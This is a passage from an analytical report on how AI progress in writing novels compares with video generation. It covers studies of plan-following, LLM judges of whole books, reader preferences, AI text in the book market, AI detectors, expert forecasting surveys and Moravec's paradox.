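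The results beyond the first chapter matter more for books. The team scored how closely each chapter followed its own plan on a scale from 1 to 7, then converted each score s to a percentage using (s − 1)/6. The average fell from 73.1% for chapter 1 to 65.4% for chapter 2 and 50.8% for the last chapter evaluated, or from about 5.4 points to 4.0 on the original scale. The decline wasn't steady, and some chapters in between scored as low as 37.2%. Part of the early drop comes from the design, because the model plans chapter 1 directly from the plan of the whole book and plans the others later.

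The model loses much of the user's request even before it starts writing prose. For original fiction, the short preview the model writes first scored 93.7% for following the request. The book plan scored only 54.2% for following the preview, and the first chapter scored 39.2% for following the book plan.

Zierstek and colleagues judge that their model doesn't follow plans well enough to generate book-length text reliably. Departing from a plan isn't always bad, since novelists often do it, but the team also reports that when the output gets long enough, the model starts repeating itself and never recovers, which is worse. So Pageshift's model doesn't reliably reach level C. Much larger models may well stick to a plan better, but the team didn't test GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 beyond the first chapter.

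### Judging a whole book

Evaluating complete novels takes a lot of work because somebody has to read them. In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) examined whether language models could do the reading. They collected 600 recent novels, averaging 121,000 tokens, and 340,000 reader reviews from Goodreads. For 150 of the books, they compared readers' average ratings with scores from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-v2.5, Mixtral 8×7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

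The models could score each chapter and average the results, update a running assessment after every chapter, or evaluate a summary of the book with a few sample passages. Updating a running assessment worked worst. The commercial models also gave the same book noticeably different scores on different runs, even at settings that should remove most randomness, so Yang and Jin averaged five runs. Scores from NovelCritique, a small model they trained on 176,000 of the reviews, matched readers' judgments better than GPT-4o's did.

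NovelCritique judges summaries, so it could miss a continuity error, such as a dead brother appearing at dinner, if the summary left it out. All 600 books were published novels, and a judge that ranks those tolerably might still fail on a generated novel with unusual faults. No automatic check for good prose is reliable, so a program that writes two drafts of a novel can't dependably pick the better one. People still have to choose, as they do between takes in AI films.

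Yang and Jin also found that, apart from readers' enjoyment and emotional response, plot and characters best explained a book's overall rating. Both plot and characters take many chapters to develop.

### Readers' preferences in short excerpts

Most blind comparisons of human and AI fiction use much shorter texts. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers and the AI models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Both received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt.

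Readers saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt side by side without labels. They chose the better-written one or, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

In the prompted condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received only the instructions. In the fine-tuned condition, the researchers gave a separate copy of GPT-4o extra training on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe each one, and trained the model to recreate the passage from its description.

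The published odds ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the ordinary odds are p/(1 − p), but the study divides the odds for the AI excerpt by the odds for the human one, which gives (p/(1 − p))². A 74% win rate becomes a ratio of about 8. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt. The fine-tuned figures are published, and the prompted figures are derived from the odds ratios.

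| Condition and question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, better written | 58% | 70% |

The experts rejected the prompted excerpts by a wide margin, partly because of clichés. Fine-tuning removed most of the signs that the text was AI-written, and they modestly preferred the fine-tuned prose, with a confidence interval of about 52% to 63%. General readers liked even the prompted prose, but they hardly agreed with one another about which excerpts were better.

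All the fine-tuned results are based on 30 AI excerpts, one per author. The human writers were also imitating someone else, so this may not have been their best work.

A 450-word excerpt is about 1% of the shortest novel that could count for level C. It is too short to show whether a model can stay consistent with earlier chapters or withhold a secret for 200 pages. The instructions also supplied the events, so the models didn't have to invent a plot. Chakrabarty and colleagues agree that models at the time couldn't sustain coherence, quality and plot over thousands of words, though they thought it only a matter of time. They put the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words at $81, compared with $25,000 for an MFA-trained writer. The $81 covers only the raw text, not the editing needed to make it a novel.

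The study makes bad prose a less convincing reason to expect a long delay. A program could plan a novel with one model and write each scene with a fine-tuned model. A 100,000-word novel would take about 220 excerpts. It is still unclear whether those scenes would together make a good book.

### AI text in the book market

Books with AI text are already on sale in large numbers. Amazon's monthly e-book releases rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary from America's National Bureau of Economic Research. The underlying study, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), used an AI detector on more than 50,000 randomly selected fiction and non-fiction titles. The detector found AI text in almost none of the books from before 2023, 30% of those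 from 2023 and 45% of those from 2024. The share passed 60% during 2025.

The books with AI text received fewer and lower ratings, but the difference in the number of ratings shrank considerably between 2023 and 2025. Most of that difference arose because inexperienced and less popular authors used AI more often. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, only a little over a third of it remained.

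The estimate of what readers gain from AI in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* has changed a lot. The paper's January 2026 version estimated that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond the price they pay, by a quarter to a half. In May, the estimated gain from AI books in 2025 was about 7%. A later revision calls the gain modest and replaces "quality" in the title with "usage", which is more accurate because the number of people who rate a book is a poor measure of how good it is.

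Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied only fiction, using the complete texts of 14,419 self-published genre novels and other fiction titles that appeared on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They also had daily sales figures from a large publisher. They counted a book as having substantial AI text if the detector flagged more than a quarter of its passages.

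Such books made up 20% of the titles but only 12% of sales and 10% of the top-selling twentieth. But their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies and earned $643,000 before Amazon's cut. None of the 14,419 titles disclosed whether it contained AI text.

The team also measured the share of each book made up of phrases of five or more words that appear in only a few earlier books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. These phrases covered 42% of the bestsellers with substantial AI text, 37% of the self-published bestsellers without any, and 19% of 200 novels that had won or been finalists for literary awards. On this measure, AI-heavy bestsellers are much closer to other self-published bestsellers than either group is to the award-recognized novels. The measure captures overlap with older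 books and does not directly assess quality.

We can't tell from sales figures how much of the work people did. A flagged novel may be the unedited output of a single request, or its author may have spent months choosing and rewriting generated scenes. It may also be a human draft that a chatbot polished, since the team counted every passage that the detector didn't label as human-written.

### Detectors and disputed authorship

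Both market studies used a detector called Pangram. In one large test, the version that Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues used wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI texts. If the detector divides a human-written novel into 200 passages, each with an independent 0.04% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9996²⁰⁰, or about 8%. A 25% threshold protects against scattered errors, but not against an author whose style consistently misleads the detector.

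AI text that detectors miss may be the bigger problem. In the reader-preference study, an earlier version of Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, also points out that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced. The market figures may therefore miss the most skilful uses of AI.

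These errors matter most when judging a single book. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues note that the publisher Hachette dropped the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an outside analysis indicated that AI had written most of it. Its authorship is disputed, as is that of *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, another withdrawn novel. A detector score can't establish who wrote either book, let alone who planned the story or revised the chapters. *Shy Girl* is evidence of what AI can do only if the analysis is right. That would mean a major publisher accepted a largely AI-generated novel before anyone had demonstrated a level D one.

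### Video and books compared

| Level | Video | Books | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a short piece | by February 2024 | 2020 | Books |
| B: a full-length work that people assemble | between June 2025 and May 2026 | probably 2023 | Books, probably |
| C: a full-length work from one request | not shown | not shown | Undecided |
| D: a level C work that named judges rate as professional | not shown | not shown | Undecided |

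AI book writing reached level A with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which could handle about 1,500 words at a time, enough for a short story. If Phenaki's blurry two-minute videos count, the video date moves to autumn 2022, which is still later. The two dates are close only if Phenaki's picture quality is acceptable and GPT-3's prose is not.

At level B, we can be more confident that books came before films than about when they arrived. Fiction with substantial AI text began to sell on Amazon in 2023, but neither market study reports how many of these titles were longer than 40,000 words or how their authors worked. Even if the first level B novel appeared a year later, it would still have come before *Cyber Border*, the earliest candidate film.

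Books are probably closer than video to level C. Raw text for a 100,000-word novel costs about $3, the whole manuscript fits into a context window, and nobody has to sort through thousands of takes. Online communities already trade recipes for turning a one-line premise into a finished novel, so some books on Amazon may be undisclosed level C works. Video has the advantage of far less story to keep straight, since the script of a 90-minute film usually runs to less than 20,000 words. Researchers could settle the question for books fairly cheaply by giving unedited generated novels to ordinary readers and checking whether they can follow the plot to the end.

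For level D, the evidence from short excerpts favours books, although a work must reach level C first. Expert readers slightly preferred prose from fine-tuned models to prose by trained writers, while critics have been unenthusiastic about even the hand-assembled films.

Video came first at none of the four levels, but it has a better claim to being first in open acceptance by the industry. Cinemas in China and the United States have shown films that their makers advertised as AI-generated. The AI-heavy novels in the Amazon sample, by contrast, sold without disclosure, and Hachette dropped *Shy Girl* after an analysis suggested AI use.

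## How well have experts predicted the order of milestones?

Since 2016, large surveys have asked AI researchers to predict when AI will reach various milestones, and enough of those milestones have now been reached to check the predictions. The researchers predicted the order a little better than chance. They ordered some easy and hard tasks correctly, but they expected machines to win at Angry Birds and fold laundry decades before winning a university mathematics competition, and the mathematics milestone was reached first.

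### Five surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the 2016 results, and Grace and colleagues reported the 2022 and 2023 results. Zhang and colleagues published the results of a similar survey that the Centre for the Governance of AI ran in 2019.

| Survey | Researchers | Response rate | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence |
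|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 | about 20% | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2019 date isn't quite comparable with the others, because that survey asked about machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker, instead of every task. Of the 524 researchers who responded, 296 gave usable forecasts.

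AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest survey. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, when they were about 21 months old, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Portfolio also reports that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences and journals where AI Impacts finds its respondents. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may also attract people who are optimistic about their field.

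A forecast of when machines will be able to do everything doesn't show which abilities will come first, so the useful questions are about narrower tasks. AI Impacts listed 32 of these in 2016 and 2022 and 39 in 2023. No respondent ranked the whole list. In 2023 each person gave dates for four tasks, so each task received about 250 answers. In 2019 each person dated three, and a milestone received 36.5 answers on average. Analysts construct the "experts' order" afterwards by comparing dates from different groups of people, so laundry may come out a year ahead of essays without any researcher having compared the two.

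### How the wording changes the answers

In its surveys, AI Impacts asks respondents when a task will be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could manage it within a year. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of feasibility to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half estimate how likely the task is to be feasible within periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years, which is the fixed-years framing.

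Asking researchers when a milestone will reach a given probability should produce forecasts that match asking how likely it is within a fixed number of years, but the second question usually produces later forecasts. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to have an even chance of producing a Top 40 song within ten years. When AI Impacts asked other researchers for the chance within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%. In 2023 the even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away with the first question and 34 with the second.

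The gap is even larger between researchers' forecasts for tasks and their forecasts for jobs. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, but of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ so much. One possible reason is that the occupation question followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

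These effects don't shift every task's predicted date by the same proportion. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compared the framings for ten of the 2016 tasks. The fixed-years answers were later for five tasks, the same for three and earlier for two. The predicted order of tasks with similar dates can therefore depend on the question's framing.

When respondents disagree widely, the predicted order of milestones can also depend on how their answers are combined. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at the raw 2023 answers about automating the work of a retail salesperson by 2043. The middle half of the answers ran from a 30% chance to a 90% chance. A few confident optimists can bring the average probability of an event to 10% early, while the median stays near zero until about half of the respondents give the event a real chance.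 A milestone that divides researchers could therefore be predicted to arrive before a less divisive one if the average is used, but after it if the median is used.

### Forecasts for ten milestones

For 2016 and 2022, the table shows the median year by which researchers expected a 50% chance of success, as listed by Alexander. Grace and colleagues published the 2023 dates as a chart in date order, so the last column shows each task's rank among the 39 tasks instead of a year.

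| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Place in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 5 |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2020 | 2024 | 3 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2021.5 | 2027 | 24 |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2 |
| Make a realistic video of a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2027 | 19 |
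| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | 20 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2026 | 2032 | 31 |
| Write fiction good enough for the New York Times best-seller list | 2046 | 2032 | 26 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | 30 |
| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 38 |

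The first 33 milestones in the 2023 order all had even odds of arriving by 2033, so milestones several places apart may have forecast dates only a year or two apart.

Many of the predicted delays are round numbers. Of the 32 medians in the 2016 survey, 15 are exactly ten years after it, and in the 2022 survey, 16 of the 32 are exactly five years after it. Researchers evidently sorted tasks into a few rough groups, such as "five years" or "ten years", so their forecasts give no order within a group. Alexander suspected that people choose a delay that sounds right for how hard a task seems, whatever the current year. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the forecast for the median milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if people had always named the same delay, and not at all if forecasts had depended only on fixed beliefs about calendar dates.

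The Putnam competition, publishable theorems and the best-selling novel moved in the opposite direction, by 24, 29 and 14 years. This change had already begun in 2019, when researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues expected success at the Putnam 29.3 years earlier than the 2016 respondents had, top-journal theorems 11.9 years earlier and a best-selling novel 24.7 years earlier. The 2019 forecasts were for public demonstration, not feasibility, which makes these shifts more striking.

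### Why the novel has two dates from 2016

Zhang and colleagues give 2059 as the 2016 forecast for the best-selling novel and 2034 as the 2019 forecast. The table above has 2046 for 2016. Both 2016 dates come from the same survey, but analysts combined the answers differently.

The 2046 date comes from people asked how many years it would take to reach even odds. Their median answer was 30 years, counted from 2016.

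Zhang and colleagues instead fitted a gamma curve, defined by a shape and a scale, to each person's three answers to show how the probability rises over time. They took the median shape and the median scale separately, drew the curve with those two values and read off the year in which it reached 50%. Because fitted curves can combine the two framings, this method also includes people asked about fixed years, who gave later forecasts.

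Even with a single framing, the methods can give different results. Suppose three researchers' answers give curves with shapes of 1, 2 and 4 and scales of 40, 10 and 20 years. These curves reach 50% after about 28, 17 and 73 years, so the median answer is 28 years. A curve with the median shape (2) and median scale (20 years) reaches 50% after about 34 years.

The 2016 forecasts for automating every occupation differ in a similar way. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives a median of 100 years, or 2116, while Grace and colleagues give 2138 for the same survey. Grace and colleagues used yet another procedure, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes as fitting a gamma curve to each response and averaging the curves. Dates from different papers therefore can't be compared unless the papers combined the answers in the same way. For example, comparing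 2046 with 2034 would make researchers' forecasts for the novel appear to have shifted half as much as Zhang and colleagues found.

### Two gradings with different results

In February 2023, Rethink Priorities graded the 2016 forecasts and found them fairly good. Alexander graded them later that year and was impressed, but he found that the 2022 forecasts had barely any relation to which tasks AI mastered first.

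| | Rethink Priorities | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 2016 | 2022 |
| Milestones met by early 2023 | 10 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Measure | Brier score | correlation between expected and actual order |
| Result | 0.21, against 0.31 with shuffled dates | about 0.1 to 0.2 |

They agreed on every milestone except the history essay. Rethink Priorities counted it as unmet, partly because a teacher had given two ChatGPT essays no more than 9 out of 20.

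Other verdicts were less clear. Zhang and colleagues counted the milestone of beating professional testers at all Atari games as met in 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark, but Rethink Priorities and Alexander both counted it as unmet. Rethink Priorities changed its mind about the strategy game StarCraft. A program had beaten the champion Serral in two games out of three, but only while he played under heavy restrictions.

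#### What the Brier score measures

A Brier score measures how far forecast probabilities were from what happened. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

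Researchers had estimated when each milestone would reach each of three probabilities. Rethink Priorities used the highest probability whose date had passed 5.5 years after the survey, or 10% if none had. Angry Birds counted as a 50% forecast because researchers had given it a 50% chance within four years and a 90% chance within six. Because the survey asked about feasibility, Rethink Priorities counted a milestone as met if somebody had demonstrated it publicly within one more year.

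This produces one forecast of 90%, seven of 50% and 24 of 10%. The 90% forecast was for poker, which machines had mastered. Six of the milestones with a 10% forecast had also happened. The total is therefore:

(6 × 0.81) + (7 × 0.25) + (19 × 0.01) = 6.80

Dividing the total by 32 gives 0.21. Six surprises contribute over two thirds of the total: making a video from a new angle, transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, answering open-ended questions, answering questions that have no settled answer, and explaining moves in a computer game.

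Rethink Priorities tested whether the researchers knew which tasks would come first by shuffling their forecasts among the milestones and recalculating the score. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the actual forecasts, and Rethink Priorities concluded that the researchers had probably had some idea of the order. But it shuffled the forecasts only once, and that shuffle scored unusually badly. With these forecasts and ten successes, the average score over all possible shuffles is 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the researchers did. Their score therefore suggests some skill at ordering, but much less than the gap between 0.21 and 0.31 implies.

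Rounding partly explains the researchers' poor score. It turned three quarters of the forecasts into 10%, so the score treats the long list of tasks expected after ten years the same as the theorems expected after fifty. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that it had written the post quickly and that its rounding penalised the researchers unfairly.

#### What a rank correlation measures

A rank correlation uses only the order of the milestones, not their dates. Kendall's version is the easiest to work out by hand. It is the number of pairs of milestones that the forecasters put in the right order, minus the number they put in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect order scores 1, an exactly reversed one scores −1, and random guesses score about 0.

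Both gradings can be right, in large part because rank correlation measures only the order of the predictions, while the Brier score depends on their timing. Someone who predicted every milestone exactly ten years too late would have a perfect rank correlation but could have a terrible Brier score. The correlation could be near zero and the Brier score tolerable if they got the overall pace right but mixed up the order of the tasks. By Rethink Priorities' estimate, the 2016 respondents expected about nine milestones by early 2023, and ten arrived. The 2022 respondents expected everything too late, including poker, which they dated to 2027, eight years after a program had beaten top professionals.

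Applying one measure to both surveys removes most of the apparent conflict. Alexander judged that AI met seven of the milestones between the 2022 survey and early 2023, and that 21 were still unmet. Each of the seven therefore came before each of the 21, so the order was already known for 7 × 21 = 147 pairs.

| Survey | Right order | Wrong order | Same date for both | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
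| 2016 | 67 | 41 | 39 | 0.18 |
| 2022 | 69 | 39 | 39 | 0.20 |

Respondents to the two surveys were about equally accurate at ordering these milestones, and neither group was very accurate. When researchers gave two milestones different dates, they got the order right a little over 60% of the time. The 2022 respondents did worse on the dates themselves, because progress sped up while their forecasts stayed about as many years away as before.

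In the 2016 survey, researchers predicted the order of milestones better than chance only when they expected a large gap between them. In 28 of the 147 pairs, they expected the two milestones at least ten years apart, and they were right about the order of all 28. For pairs with an expected gap of six years or less, they got 39 right and 41 wrong. No pair had an expected gap between six and ten years.

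### The ten milestones in December 2026

Nearly four more years of progress have changed which milestones have been met, especially in mathematics. In the table below, "not shown" means that no public demonstration clearly meets the milestone's wording, and "disputed" means that informed people could reasonably disagree about whether one does.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | Verdict | Main evidence |
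|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 2019 | met in 2019 | Pluribus beat top professionals |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | not shown | unmet in Alexander's grading, with no well-known win since |
| Laundry | 2021.5 | not shown | robots in public demonstrations were slower than shop staff |
| History essay | 2023 | met in 2023 | GPT-4's result in a US history exam |
| New-angle video | 2026 | met in 2021 | Alexander and Rethink Priorities both count it |
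| Top 40 song | 2026 | disputed | an AI-generated song led a Billboard sales chart |
| 5 km race | 2026 | disputed | a robot's time in the 2026 Beijing half-marathon |
| Best-selling fiction | 2046 | disputed | blind tests of excerpts, and sales of AI-heavy novels |
| Putnam competition | 2051 | met in 2025 | DeepSeek's score on the 2024 paper |
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | disputed | AI solutions to open Erdős problems |

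OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 provides good enough evidence to settle the argument about the essay. The model got the top grade in the Advanced Placement US History exam, which includes essays and which American high school students take for university credit.

The Putnam verdict is also fairly secure. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human entrant scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so some could have leaked into the training data. But the start-up Axiom Math reported solving all 12 problems on the December 2025 exam, with proofs that a computer could check. It took longer than contestants are allowed on some of them.

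Research mathematics is harder to judge because the milestone requires a machine to prove top-journal theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. The mathematician Terence Tao keeps a public record of AI work on the problems left by Paul Erdős, and it includes complete solutions by AI systems. But Erdős had already posed those problems, and few of their solutions would be published in a top journal. People could therefore disagree about whether the milestone has been met, depending on whether they care mainly about proving new results or insist on the full wording.

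The wording of the song milestone requires only that the song be good enough to reach the Top 40. "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country download sales in November 2025. Few people buy downloads now, so a song can lead that chart with a few thousand sales, which is much easier than reaching the Top 40 of the main chart. But plenty of songs good enough for the Top 40 never reach it, so the lack of an AI-generated hit doesn't show that AI can't write a song that good.

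Robots may have reached the running milestone exactly when experts predicted. According to the organisers of Beijing's humanoid half-marathon in April 2026, a robot from the phone maker Honor finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. It averaged just under 12 minutes per 5 km, faster than the men's road record of 12:49. However, it ran in its own lane and hasn't raced the fastest runners over 5 km, which the milestone requires.

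The label for the laundry milestone is uncertain, because Physical Intelligence and Figure showed robots folding clothes in 2024 and 2025, and a faster machine may have appeared since. Alexander's summary table also makes the milestone sound harder than it is. It describes the task as folding "as well as the best humans", but the survey's standard was only the quality and speed of the median employee in a clothing shop.

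Angry Birds is the hardest case to judge. The surveys count a milestone as feasible if a large laboratory could reach it within a year. The large laboratories have shown little interest in the game, so the lack of a winning program is poor evidence about whether they could build one. The milestone may have been feasible for some time.

The evidence on fiction in the previous section can support either verdict. Experts slightly preferred fine-tuned AI prose in excerpts of up to 450 words, and a short story would count under the survey's definition. But no judge has shown that a complete AI-written work is good enough for the best-seller list, and sales alone are not enough to show this.

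### Counting the pairs

Ten milestones make 45 pairs. A pair counts as undecided if its order depends on a disputed verdict or if AI has met neither milestone.

| Kind of pair | Right | Wrong | Same forecast | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither milestone disputed (15) | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| One met, one disputed (16) | 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One not shown, one disputed (8) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Both disputed (6) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
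| All pairs (45) | 18 | 8 | 3 | 16 |

In the first row, the researchers correctly put poker ahead of Angry Birds, laundry, the essay, the video and the Putnam (five pairs), and the essay and the video ahead of the Putnam (two pairs). They wrongly put Angry Birds and laundry ahead of the essay, the video and the Putnam (six pairs), and the essay ahead of the video (one pair). Nobody knows yet whether Angry Birds or laundry will come first.

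The second row covers poker, the video and the essay, which all came before the four disputed milestones, however those disputes are settled. The researchers predicted the right order for ten of these twelve pairs. In the other two, they predicted the same date for the video as for the song and the race.

The row's other four pairs all include the Putnam. It came before the theorems, as predicted, but it also came before the race, which researchers had expected to happen 25 years before the Putnam. Whether it came before the song and the fiction depends on when, if ever, one counts those milestones as met.

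The predicted order is right for 18 of the 26 decided pairs and wrong for 8, which gives a rank correlation of (18 − 8)/26 = 0.38. If AI has met none of the four disputed milestones, two more pairs are decided, both wrong, and the correlation falls to 0.29. If AI has met all four, they came before Angry Birds and laundry, so eight more pairs are decided, all wrong, and the correlation falls to 0.06.

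Half of the pairs the researchers ordered correctly involve poker, the easiest milestone on the list to predict. A program beat leading professionals at two-player poker within a year of the survey. Without poker, the researchers got nine pairs right and eight wrong. The ten milestones also aren't a random sample. They include some of the survey's best-known surprises, so the full list of 32 might give a better score.

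The 2022 respondents ordered the remaining milestones better. Leaving out poker and the new-angle video, which AI had already mastered by then, they got eight decided pairs right and two wrong, compared with six right and five wrong for the 2016 respondents. Both of the 2022 respondents' mistakes involved Angry Birds. Counting the disputed milestones as met would add eight wrong pairs for each group.

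### What came early and what came late

Rethink Priorities judged in 2023 that text generation and coding had progressed faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly. Five of the six surprises in its Brier score involved language or code. Mathematics has since become the most extreme case of faster progress than expected. In 2016, the Putnam was expected to be the ninth of the ten milestones to be met, but it was the fourth that AI clearly met.

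Angry Birds and laundry have fallen furthest in the order, from second and third place to fifth at best. But another game, poker, arrived in the year researchers expected, and so did the running robot if the Beijing result counts.

The surveys' closest comparison to video generation and book writing is between producing a video of a scene from a new angle and writing best-selling fiction. In 2016, researchers expected the video milestone 20 years before the fiction one, and they had the order right. By 2022, the expected gap had shrunk to five years. The 2016 respondents had done no better than chance at ordering milestones they expected to be that close together.

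## Which properties of a task make it fall early?

Survey forecasts give dates but few reasons. Researchers have proposed properties that should make a task easy or hard for machines, which would let a forecaster predict the order in which capabilities arrive without a survey. The main ones are how long ago humans evolved the skill, how much training material exists, whether a program can check the result, how long the task takes a person, which mental abilities it needs, and how many mistakes an audience will accept. Forecasts based on any one of these properties are wrong about at least one well-known case, and different properties lead to different forecasts for video and books.

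### Old skills and new skills

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it ..." People now call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolution. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine how animals see and move, whereas he thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People therefore find catching a ball easier than algebra because they inherit excellent machinery for catching but not for algebra. In a discussion on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Moravec said that early AI researchers had made the mistake of "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". Researchers still use the evolutionary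 explanation, for example in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026).

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated how much computing the old skills need. The retina detects about a million edges and movements, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess with the equivalent of about a thirtieth of that. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second in the 2020s.

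The paradox therefore implies an order in which machines should master skills, with those that need the most computing last. In a 1997 passage reproduced by LifeArchitect.ai, Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers gradually flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction at the peaks. Much of this has held up. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, object recognition improved greatly around 2012, and robots in public demonstrations still fold laundry more slowly than shop staff.

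In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers are interested in tasks that are easy only for people, because human success proves that a solution exists, and in tasks that are easy only for machines, because those are useful. They seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. If 100 tasks were spread evenly over these four groups, knowing how hard a task is for people would not help predict how hard it is for machines. But if researchers ignore the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines, so the paradox seems to hold without exception.

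Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because reasoning may depend on the older perceptual and common-sense skills, in which case machines can't master it separately. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules. Narayanan's main counterexample is vision, which was considered a typical hard, old skill until deep learning and graphics chips produced a breakthrough. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Moravec had said that machine perception needed cheap computing, which the graphics chips supplied. But the breakthrough in vision is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a guarantee that household robots are far away.

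Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, defended a narrower version. A skill should be hard for machines only if it is old and natural selection strongly rewarded doing it better. Such selection also makes people similar in ability. Almost everyone walks well, for example, while the best mathematicians are far better at math than the average person. Erdil therefore suggested that machines should master a task sooner the larger the gap between ordinary people and the best, given equal training. He expected novels, music, digital art, software and scientific research to be among the earlier tasks, and plumbing, car repair and surgery to come later. These predictions are concrete, but they do not separate novels from digital art.

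*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) uses Erdil's argument to score more than 19,000 tasks in a US government database of occupations. Three language models rated each task from 0 to 2 on four properties: the spread in human performance, the amount of training data, the need for know-how that people can't put into words, and any advantage of the brain's own algorithms. Management, science and engineering jobs scored as the most exposed to automation, and construction, farming and maintenance jobs as the least. Graphic designers had the third-highest score of any occupation. These results fit Erdil's forecast, but Schaal compared the scores with other indices, not with later events, and some examples in the instructions may have influenced the models' ratings.

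Polanyi's paradox, which concerns the know-how property, implies that a skill people can't explain should be hard to program. It is named after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. Language models still learned to write passable dialogue from examples, even though novelists can rarely explain how they write good dialogue.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) comes closest to the test Narayanan asked for, but it covers only office-style work on a computer. It compared the average scores of five AI models with estimates of how long people would need for its tasks.

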